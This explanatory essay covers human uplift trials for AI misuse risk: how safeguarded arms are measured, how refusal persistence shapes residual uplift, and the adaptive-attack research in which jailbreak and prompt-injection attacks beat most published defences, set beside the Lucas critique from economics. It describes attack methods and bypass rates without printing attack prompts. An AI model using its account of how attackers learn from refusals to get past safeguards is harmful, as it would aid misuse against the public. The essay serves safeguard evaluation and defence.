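# Adaptive attackers and static safeguards in human uplift evaluations

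## What does a human uplift trial measure, and what changes when the model has safeguards?

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the help of an AI model. AI companies and government institutes run these trials mostly to judge the risk of misuse, such as whether a large language model would bring someone closer to making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. *Uplift* is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools the person would otherwise have.

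Human uplift trials differ from most safety tests because they compare the model with other tools. A developer can put dangerous questions to a model and ask experts to mark the answers, but a high mark doesn't show whether a search engine would have helped the reader just as much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines harmful capability uplift as the gain over what conventional tools already allow. Definitions of uplift still vary. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute reserves it for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies a gain, though people sometimes do no better with the model, or do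 worse.

### Participants, control tools and scores

Human uplift trials can't recruit real terrorists, so they all use stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. The interviewees said the stand-ins are usually students, professionals and subject experts, whose motives and constraints are quite unlike an attacker's. The trials they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

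*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on paper, and ended with 527 participants. They wanted people with only a little knowledge. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Everyone read a profile of about a page describing a fictional attacker's life history and motives, then wrote a plan from his position.

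The organisers of a trial divide participants into groups, called *arms*, usually at random, so that the arms differ on average only in the tools they have. People in the *control arm* work without the model, but most often with a search engine. A real attacker would at least have the internet, and a control arm without it would make any model look dangerous. Search engines now return answers written by AI, which makes the comparison less clean, so some developers have restricted control participants to something like "2023 level online resources", a phrase that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, takes from Anthropic. Control participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home, which improves the control arm's results and shrinks the measured uplift.

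Scoring depends on the task. In the Amazon trial, experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which arm the plan came from. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorist operations read every plan, and the organisers added another reader when scores differed widely. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early trial with GPT-4, also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found the work. Laboratory trials can count who finishes a procedure. The easiest score to reason with is this success rate, the share of an arm's participants who complete the task.

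### Kinds of safeguard

The public seldom gets the most dangerous form of a model, because developers add *safeguards*, measures that stop people misusing the model. Without them, the same model is a *helpful-only model*, which answers all requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible full set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. These can be sorted by what each one acts on.

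Two kinds of safeguard act on individual requests. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline requests when answering would help with serious harm. Filters, called "classifiers" in the literature, are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user, and can block either.

Other safeguards act on an account. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account under another name. Developers can also ban accounts after repeated suspicious requests. The imaginary developer first suspends the user, then warns them, then bans them, and a human reviewer passes the worst cases to the police. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also lists tiered access, where what a person may do with the model depends on who they have shown themselves to be.

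The remaining safeguards work over time, as developers repair the weaknesses exposed by *bypasses*, which are ways of getting a safeguarded model to answer what it should refuse. In Clymer and colleagues' scenario, the developer pays outsiders to report new bypasses and retrains the model and the filters on them every 24 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards in much the same way, into system, access and maintenance safeguards.

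Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data. Unlike the measures above, this changes what the model knows. A helpful-only version of such a model would also lack that knowledge, so the effect would show up as a weaker model rather than a stronger safeguard.

A trial's length affects which safeguards it tests. A participant who spends one afternoon on an account supplied by the organisers will meet refusals and filters. But he has little to fear from a ban if the organisers will replace the account, and the provider will not repair its safeguards before he goes home. In a trial that runs for months, the safeguards may change partway through. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher on a cybersecurity trial who had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after the provider updated it.

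### Three comparisons

Suppose a trial has three arms. The control arm has a search engine, a second arm also has the helpful-only model, and the *safeguarded arm* has the same model with its safeguards switched on. Suppose 10% of the control arm, 25% of the helpful-only arm and 12% of the safeguarded arm complete the task. These rates are invented, but a low control rate is realistic. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a laboratory trial in which 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with a model completed the workflow, a difference well within chance.

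| Comparison | Arithmetic | Difference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only against control | 25% − 10% | 15 percentage points | What the model could add if nothing held it back |
| Safeguarded against control | 12% − 10% | 2 percentage points | *Residual uplift*, what remains with the safeguards on |
| Helpful-only against safeguarded | 25% − 12% | 13 percentage points | What the safeguards take away |

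The differences add up, 2 and 13 making 15, so any two of them fix the third.

Developers tend to want the helpful-only comparison first, because if people do no better with an unrestricted model than with a search engine, there is little for safeguards to prevent. Anthropic made this comparison in its trials of planning to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, since the aim was to learn the most that the model could do. The trials were small, with groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants who had up to two days for the work (Future of Life Institute, *Human uplift trials*, 2025). In the industry practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a danger threshold without safeguards then goes through a second assessment, of the risk that remains once safeguards are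 in place. The matching quantity in a trial is residual uplift, the uplift that people still get from the model with its safeguards on.

Vaccaro and colleagues would report uplift as a ratio instead, which gives 2.5 for the helpful-only arm and 1.2 for the safeguarded arm. Ratios let readers compare trials that use different scores. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control arm succeeds, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. Percentage points are more useful here because they can be added together and are closer to what policymakers presumably care about, which is how many more attempts would succeed. A ratio of 3 could mean a rise from 10% to 30% or from 0.1% to 0.3%.

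### Where the 12% comes from

The model adds 15 points and its safeguards remove 13 of them, or 87%, but these figures depend on the participants as well as the product. The dependence is mild in the helpful-only arm, where people who are used to chatbots get more out of them but nobody has to decide what to do about a refusal. In the safeguarded arm, any participant might have to make that decision.

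A crude model shows how much hangs on that decision. Take a safeguarded arm of 600 people and assume that each of them runs into refusals early on. (In practice they may not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial with safeguarded models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information.) Assume too that anyone who gets past the refusals does as well as the helpful-only arm, with a 25% chance of success, and that anyone who does not get past them falls back on the search engine and has the control arm's 10%. If *q* is the share of participants who get through, then

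safeguarded success rate = 10% + *q* × (25% − 10%),

and residual uplift is *q* times 15 points.

Suppose 120 of the 600 people keep trying after a refusal, and two in three of them get past the safeguards. Of those 80 people, 20 complete the task. The other 520 use the search engine, and 52 of them complete it. In total, 72 of the 600 succeed, which is the 12% in the example.

If the trial is repeated with the same model and filters but more persistent participants, residual uplift can rise with no change to the safeguards. Say 360 of the 600 participants now keep trying, and two in three of them again get through, which makes 240. Of those 240, 60 succeed, as do 36 of the other 360 participants. The success rate is 96 in 600, or 16%, and residual uplift has risen from 2 percentage points to 6.

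Instead of retrying after a refusal, some participants may switch to a different model. Others may drop the task, which control participants have less reason to do because they never meet a refusal. The table shows these cases with the control rate held at 10%.

| What the 600 participants do after a refusal | Successes | Success rate | Residual uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 retry and 80 get through; the rest use the search engine | 72 | 12% | 2 points |
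| 360 retry and 240 get through; the rest use the search engine | 96 | 16% | 6 points |
| All 600 retry and 400 get through; the rest use the search engine | 120 | 20% | 10 points |
| 120 retry and 80 get through; 180 of the rest abandon the task | 54 | 9% | −1 point |
| 120 retry and 80 get through; 120 of the rest switch to another model that gives them a 20% chance | 84 | 14% | 4 points |

The figure is negative because discouraged volunteers quit, not because the safeguarded model makes attackers worse at attacking. The last row is also hard to interpret, since 2 of its 4 points come from another developer's model. If attackers could use that model anyway, the control arm should have it too. If 120 of 600 control participants then used it, the control rate would rise to 12% and residual uplift would fall back to 2 points.

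The crude model leaves out a good deal. Someone who gets through after hours of trying has less time left for the task, and people who would normally have quit are probably worse at getting through than those who persist unprompted. Both effects would lower the 16% figure. The model also has every participant working alone, whereas attackers can share what works, which would raise it. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but the result would still depend on what participants do after a refusal under any reasonable refinement of the model. Recruiting more participants would not remove that dependence, because a trial with 60,000 people who give up easily would only give a very precise estimate for that kind of participant.

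Organisers influence how volunteers behave, whether they mean to or not, through the pay, the time limit, the instructions and the number of accounts they allow. Reading about an attacker's grievances does not give a volunteer the attacker's reasons to persist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky through someone's intentions and actions, so uplift should be defined from an explicit account of the risk.

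The safeguarded arm could represent how volunteers behave on their own, which may mean stopping at the first refusal, or how a novice attacker would behave. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. To estimate how hard it is for a novice attacker to get past the safeguards, they would use a *red team*, people whom the developer pays to attack the system. They want the red team to be more competent than the novice, so that any error is on the side of caution. The standard that Anthropic applied to its safeguards in May 2025 called for robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In the invented example, the 12% arm would be a poor test of that robustness, because four in five of its participants gave up on the model after being refused.

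## Why did machine-learning security stop relying on fixed attacks?

Long before anyone ran an uplift trial, machine-learning researchers were testing defences against attackers who gave up too early. The problem first arose with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. Such a picture is called an *adversarial example*. Many researchers proposed defences, and at first most of them tested their defences by running a published attack and counting how often it still worked.

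In a *static test*, the tester fixes the attack in advance and does not change it when it fails. An *adaptive attacker* changes approach in response to the defence and earlier failures.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures, which seven papers had proposed within about a year. They tested each method against up to three attackers, one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew how it had been trained but had no copy, and one who knew everything about it. All ten methods failed against attackers who designed attacks to evade them. On images of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the altered pictures when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the pictures to evade that detector, they succeeded every time and had to alter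 the pictures only about 10% more.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences would hold against an attacker with full access to the classifier. The usual attack program changes a picture in small steps, calculating each time which change would mislead the classifier most. Seven of the defences disrupted that calculation, so the program stalled and the defences looked robust, although misleading pictures still existed. With attacks that avoided the stall, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The better of the remaining two defences trains the classifier on attacks generated afresh during training, and that classifier still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

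In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no developers had tested their defences against purpose-built attacks in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by the time they wrote. They still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they picked, leaving most of the classifiers no more accurate under attack than undefended ones. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without refitting it to their own. Although such an attack is called adaptive, it is close to a static test of the new defence.

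Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't establish a failure rate for defences in general. They did report on every defence they selected, though, rather than only the ones they could break.

In all three studies, the researchers let the attacker know how the defence works. This rule comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that a defence should not depend on keeping its mechanism secret. Athalye and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one way through, while the defender has to show that there is none. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security unless the attacker tried hard. The problem remains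 open for images, and according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence combines provable guarantees with practical robustness at the scale of deployed systems.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that developers commonly tested defences on prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a general-purpose attack program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the testing of defences for image models ten years earlier.

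Researchers took twelve published defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each. They used four kinds of attack. The first was an automated search that used the same kind of calculation as the image attacks. The second was also an automated search, in which a language model varied the most promising attempts. For the third, the researchers trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The fourth relied on people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest.

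Ten of the twelve defences guard mainly against *prompt injection*, where an outsider hides instructions in an e-mail or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop users from bypassing the model's safeguards.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% against all three |
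| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | About 90% or more against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% against one; the attackers got past the other in every case |

Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For one, they reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same benchmark.

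A static test can also fail to tell a defended model from an undefended one. Nasr and colleagues ran one standard injection attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never worked. Their automated search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios. If someone had added a worthless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with only the standard attack, the filter would have appeared to be fully effective.

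The contest's top prize was $8,000, and the organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful entry in each challenge. Contestants did not know which defences, if any, they faced. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. Most individual submissions failed, and fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with one of the instruction-based defences. These low rates are hard to interpret because the prize for brevity gave people a reason to keep submitting after they had won.

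The results for the two defences against bypasses bear most directly on uplift trials. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an answer it should have refused, whether or not the answer would have helped anyone complete a harmful task.

### Persistence and learning

Some of the difference between a static test and a determined attacker has nothing to do with cleverness. Suppose that each request has a 5% chance of getting past a safeguard, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is

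1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 95% when *n* is 60. The attacker in this example learns nothing and simply keeps going.

The table compares him with two others. One learns, so his chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with every request. The other repeats the same request to a safeguard that always gives it the same verdict, so if the request fails once, it always fails. The numbers are invented.

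| Requests sent | Persists without learning | Learns as he goes | Repeats one request with a fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | over 99% | 5% |

A test that allows one request per attacker would show a 5% success rate for all three. The first two eventually get through, but the learner needs 20 requests to reach a 95% chance of success and the other needs 59. The difference matters when requests are limited. If the provider bans an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a single account has a 40% chance of getting through without learning and a 63% chance with it. A longer trial would raise both attackers' success rates, and its organisers couldn't tell from the final rate which kind of attacker they had recruited.

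Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran an experiment that separates the two effects in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, itself included, in 21 scenarios, such as trying to make a coding assistant reveal another user's (invented) password. Each model attacked each target five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered the earlier ones, but the defender started each round with no memory of them.

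In the first round, the attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and the overall rate was still rising at the end. This increase combines the effects of persistence and learning. To separate them, Jain and colleagues used three scenarios and ran 36 contests with attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and 36 with attackers who could not. Both groups had 15 attempts per contest. The attackers with memory won 13 contests, and those without it won none in about 540 attempts.

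In those scenarios, learning accounted for almost all of the gain. The sample is small, and a model with no memory probably writes much the same thing each time, which would put it closer to the last column of the table than to the first. Persistence may still help against other safeguards, but the result suggests that testing only with many repeats of a fixed set of attacks would miss most of what an adaptive attacker finds. People remember their earlier attempts, so volunteers in an uplift trial who keep trying will resemble the attackers with a memory.

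The success rate also depended on the attacker. Across all contests against the same three defenders, Opus won 16.8%, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. The result of the invented 600-person trial depended on its volunteers in the same way.

Once one person has worked out an attack, others may be able to use it without learning to develop their own. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful sequences of messages and replayed them unchanged, three times against each model. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the model that the sequence had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two. A novice who has a working attack may therefore do far better than their own skill would suggest, at least until the provider fixes the weakness.

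*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf by calling software tools. It compared fixed attacks from an established benchmark with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker read every refusal and changed the attack after each message. With no added defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% against one running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The adaptive attacks succeeded 66.3% and 73.9% of the time.

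The adaptive attacker had five attempts per scenario and the fixed attacker had one, but the extra attempts explain very little of the difference, since five independent attempts with a 0.2% success rate would succeed only about 1% of the time. Adaptation may not explain all the rest, because the adaptive attacker could also rewrite the user's messages to the agent and the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

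Man and colleagues also used their adaptive attacker to improve a guardrail, a separate model that checks each proposed action. The guardrail and the attacker both improved over several rounds against each other. Averaged over three agents, the guardrail cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 78.4% to 14.1%. A static test could hardly have detected this improvement, because fixed attacks succeeded only 0.1% of the time to begin with. The 14.1% was measured against one attacking model, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

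### Knowledge, feedback and budget

An adaptive attacker can have three advantages over a fixed attack: knowledge of the defence, feedback from it, and the budget to keep trying. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish attacks fitted to a defence in advance from attacks that adjust while interacting with it. The first kind requires knowledge, and the second requires feedback.

Knowing how the defence worked mattered less against MELON, one of the hidden-check defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, than against the detector that caught 98.5% of attacks designed without such knowledge and none designed with it. Their automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how it works and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so most of the success came from feedback and repeated attempts. This is evidence against relying on a novice's ignorance of the safeguards to stop him, although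 these attacks came from a capable search program.

Even the wording of a refusal can give attackers feedback. Man and colleagues found that attackers succeeded 30.3% of the time against a guardrail that gave no reasons for its refusals, and 39.3% of the time against one that followed hand-written rules for explaining them. An uplift trial that replaces the product's real refusal messages with a standard notice would therefore change what participants can learn, and possibly how many of them bypass the safeguards.

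Researchers sometimes give attackers more feedback than ordinary users get. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a chatbot user usually sees only that a request failed. The automated success rates against filters may well be too high for ordinary attackers as a result. But the people in the contest had less information and still got past the filters hundreds of times.

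The automated search was allowed 800 attempts per scenario but seldom needed that many. Where it succeeded, the median number of attempts to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, and the success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. Adding attackers also helps, with diminishing returns. In Jain and colleagues' contests, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost.

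A real provider can make those attempts harder by banning accounts, a risk that attackers did not face in either study. A hundred blocked requests about weapons from one account would probably lead to a ban. The closest evidence comes from a further comparison by Jain and colleagues, in which a defending model that remembered earlier rounds lost 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% for one that started afresh each time.

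### How far the lesson reaches

Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to learn whether a defence is effective at all, "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". They would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it within a day.

This is the right standard for judging whether a defence is sound. Someone estimating residual uplift instead needs to know how many attackers of a particular kind would get through, and how much effort it would take them. In the crude model of the safeguarded arm, *q* was the share of participants who get past the refusals. The twelve broken defences suggest that *q* can come close to 1 for experts with time and equipment, but they are little evidence about a biology student with a laptop and a few weeks. If getting past the safeguards takes him a day,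 the delay might be trivial in a plan that needs months, or it might make him give up. A trial therefore has to measure the hours of effort as well as the success rate.

If the strongest attackers make a serious effort and fail, a novice will presumably fail too. This is why Clymer and colleagues want a red team more competent than the attacker it represents. Testing with such a team can reassure a developer, but if the red team succeeds, the novice's chances remain unknown.

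Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a different criticism of the image literature in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that defence papers mostly studied abstract games that matched no real security problem. Researchers usually let the attacker make only tiny changes to a given picture, although few real attackers work under that restriction. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past a program that recognises copyrighted video. His viewers don't mind if he crops the picture or films a television screen, so a defence against tiny changes would do little to stop him.

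They ask researchers to state the rules in advance, including what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The restrictions on the attacker should be meaningful but still let him do damage, and at least one realistic case should justify them. They also warn that if the attacker has an easier way to reach his goal than fooling the system, these rules may not capture what matters about security. In a misuse case, the attacker's goal is to complete the harmful task, and bypassing the safeguard is only one way to do that.

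Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first and whether the game repeats. The defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first, because any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed range of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A static test puts the attacker in this position. When a company releases a model, the company moves first, attackers respond to what they find, and the company can then repair the weaknesses they expose.

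Realistic rules create their own risk, because a developer who is allowed to restrict the attacker can keep adding restrictions until the safeguards look good. One check is to ask where each restriction comes from. The limits on money and experience in Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice describe the attacker the developer is worried about. But if a trial is meant to represent someone who might spend months on a plan, a limit of one afternoon and one account comes from the organisers' budget.

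## What does the Lucas critique say, and does it carry over to misuse?

Economists ran into a similar problem when governments began using statistical models to forecast the effects of policy changes. The models were equations fitted to past data, for example on how much households spend out of a given income. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such equations describe decisions people made with the old policy in mind. If the government changes the policy, people will decide differently and the fitted equations will stop working. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

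Lucas admitted that most of the idea was already in the work of others. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces it to Ragnar Frisch, who raised the problem in the early days of econometrics when he criticised Jan Tinbergen's models.

### The argument

Leaving out the dates, the formula is

y = F(x, θ(λ), ε).

*y* is the outcome, *x* is the conditions people face, *ε* is chance, *θ* describes how people behave, and *λ* is the policy. A change of policy affects the outcome directly, by changing the conditions, and indirectly, by changing the behaviour. The forecasters Lucas criticised left out the indirect effect and treated *θ* as fixed. They could not detect this mistake with data from a single policy, because *θ* stays the same when *λ* does not change. Lucas conceded that their short-run forecasts were very good, but denied that this was evidence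 about what would happen under a different policy.

His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be low and output high when inflation was high, and many economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas imagined firms that each see the price of their own product rise. A firm should produce more if only its own price has gone up, but not if all prices have. It can't tell which has happened, so it guesses from experience, and attributes to its own market a share

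θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any unexpected price rise. In this formula, τ² measures how much the prices of different products move relative to one another, and σ² measures how far the general price level strays from what people expect. Output then follows

output above trend = θ × β × (inflation − expected inflation),

where *β* is how readily firms shift production from one period to another.

As an invented example, let τ² be 4, σ² be 1 and *β* be 0.5, so that *θ* is 0.8. Inflation has averaged 2% and firms expect 2%. In a year when it happens to reach 5%, output is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.2% above trend. A forecaster who plots output against inflation for past years sees this relationship and tells the government that 5% inflation will raise output by 1.2%. The government then holds inflation at 5% every year. Firms come to expect 5%, so the bracket in the formula falls to zero and the gain disappears.

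If the new policy also makes inflation erratic, say with σ² at 16, then *θ* drops to 0.2. Firms have learned that they can infer little about their own market from price rises, so a surprise of 3 points raises output by only 0.3%. Lucas expected *β* to be fairly stable, because it depends on technology and tastes, and saw no reason for τ² to change systematically with the government's management of demand. Quantities like these, which stay the same when the policy changes, are *policy-invariant*.

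Ignoring the change in behaviour can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Other economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms expected it to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy its machines now. Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate for a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, and about 7 times that estimate for a credit that constantly comes and goes.

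Teachers often explain the critique with Fort Knox, the vault where the US government keeps much of its gold, though the example is not in the 1976 paper. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, because the guards keep criminals away. An analyst who took the number of robberies as a fixed fact about criminals would wrongly conclude that the government could save money by dismissing the guards. If the guards left, criminals would reconsider robbing it.

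### Carrying it over to safeguards

A provider could easily make the Fort Knox mistake. Suppose it installs strict filters, finds few dangerous requests in its logs, and concludes that hardly anyone wants to misuse the model. But some people may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal. The same formula applies to an uplift trial, with the safeguards taking the place of the government's policy.

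| Term | In the inflation example | In an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | Output | Whether the participant completes the task |
| *x* | The prices that firms see | The task, the time limit and the tools |
| *λ* | The average and variability of inflation | The safeguards |
| *θ* | The share of a price rise that a firm attributes to its own market | The shares of refused participants who give up, retry or switch tools |
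| *ε* | Shocks to the economy | Luck |

In the invented trial of 600 people, residual uplift was only 2 percentage points because 120 of them kept trying after a refusal. Suppose the others stopped because the organisers had copied the provider's rule of banning accounts after repeated refusals. The provider now wants to know what would happen if it kept the filters but dropped the bans. If it assumes that people would behave the same way, it will again count 120 people retrying and conclude that the bans make no difference. But without bans, someone who tries again loses only a little time. If 360 people now keep trying, residual uplift rises to 6 points, as it did with the more persistent volunteers.

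The share of participants who give up is therefore a *θ*, and it is risky to assume that a share measured under one set of safeguards will hold under another. An attacker's goals, skill, budget and alternatives are better candidates for policy-invariant quantities, though each needs a qualification.

- **Goals.** Someone who wants to cause mass casualties presumably wants that whichever filter a company installs. He may still settle for a lesser plan if the first one looks hopeless.
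- **Skill.** What he knows at the start doesn't depend on the safeguards, but what he knows after a month of dealing with them does.
- **Budget.** His savings and free time are given. The part of them that he spends on getting past safeguards is a choice, and so belongs in *θ*.
- **Alternatives.** The other models he could use don't depend on one company's safeguards. They would depend on a law that bound every company, so whether they count as invariant depends on whose policy is changing.

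A crude decision rule shows why these quantities are useful. Suppose a person retries as long as the chance of getting through on the next attempt, multiplied by what getting through is worth to him, exceeds the ten minutes an attempt takes. Getting through is worth five hours of effort to a volunteer who hopes for a bonus, and 500 hours to a committed attacker. When the chance is 5%, the volunteer's expected gain is 15 minutes, so he retries. If the provider improves its filter and cuts the chance to 2%, his expected gain falls to six minutes and he quits. The attacker's expected gain is still ten hours, so he carries on. A trial with such volunteers would therefore show a deterrent effect that the filter doesn't have on committed attackers.

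### Where the parallel weakens

Lucas's examples rely mainly on expectations. Firms know the policy, or come to know it, and plan around it. He thought their response could be predicted only when the government changes its rules openly and people understand the change. If the government follows no announced pattern, he argued, people learn of the change gradually, and their behaviour shifts in a way that is "unsystematic, and econometrically unpredictable". He therefore recommended that governments compare announced rules and tell citizens what they plan to do.

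A company can hardly do that with its filters, so attackers have to learn about them by trying. This makes the attackers' response harder to derive from theory but easier to observe. An experimenter can watch volunteers get a refusal and record what they do over the next few hours, whereas a central bank can't rerun a decade under a different rule.

Expectations still matter for deterrence. A person who assumes the model will refuse, or that the company will report him, may never open an account. Most trials can't measure this, since the organisers give participants the model and ask them to use it.

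The number of people involved also differs. In the inflation example, Lucas averages over many markets, so their peculiarities cancel out. The attackers a developer fears most may be a handful of people, and a single success may be a catastrophe. If five attackers each have an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. They may also differ so much in skill and persistence that an average taken from volunteers describes none of them.

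Finally, Lucas's firms have no interest in defeating the government's policy, and the tax credit shows that their reaction can even make a policy more effective. An attacker, however, changes his approach because he thinks the new one will work better. An evaluator who ignores adaptation will therefore usually overestimate the safeguards.

### How large is the shift?

The critique establishes that behaviour can change with the policy, but it gives no general estimate of how much. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence supporting the critique. They also tested and rejected it using British data on the demand for money, and reported that numerous other studies had rejected it for other economic relations. Supporting evidence is scarce partly because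 many who cited the paper assumed the critique held without testing it.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how large the shift should have been in the United States, where the central bank began to react much more strongly to inflation around 1980. He built an artificial economy in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so the critique applies by construction. Each simulated history ran for 120 quarters under a rule like the old one, then 120 under a rule like the new one, and he generated 5,000 histories for each combination of rules and assumptions. He fitted each history with a simple model of the sort Lucas had criticized, which relies only on past values, and tested whether its parameters had changed at the halfway point.

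The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. When people were forward-looking and the rule did change, it detected a shift in 6% of histories in the median case and 15.8% at most. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest figure rose to 45.4%. He concluded that the critique is right in theory but made little difference for changes of the size the United States had experienced. He also warned that the simple model might be unsuitable for judging policies outside past experience.

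Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that such tests are poor at detecting the shift. The standard tests assume that random disturbances to the economy are the same size before and after the policy change. In the United States the disturbances became smaller after the early 1980s, and in Lubik and Surico's simulated economy the policy change itself made them smaller. When they allowed for this change in size, they found that the critique mattered in both simulated and US data. The dispute is therefore partly about statistical power, and a failure to find a shift is weak evidence that none occurred.

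Rudebusch's analysis nevertheless separates two things that also determine the answer for safeguards, namely how much the policy changes and how strongly behaviour depends on it. For a small change, roughly,

change in θ ≈ (sensitivity of θ to λ) × (change in λ).

If a provider adjusts a filter to block slightly more requests, the behaviour recorded in last year's trial may be a fair guide to how people will behave afterwards. Going from a helpful-only model to one that refuses is a large change, and users notice it at once because it blocks what they are trying to do. The security tests, in which adaptive attackers broke defences that had held against fixed attacks, suggest that determined attackers can respond strongly to a change in safeguards. How strongly novices respond is a separate question that evidence about central banks can't settle.

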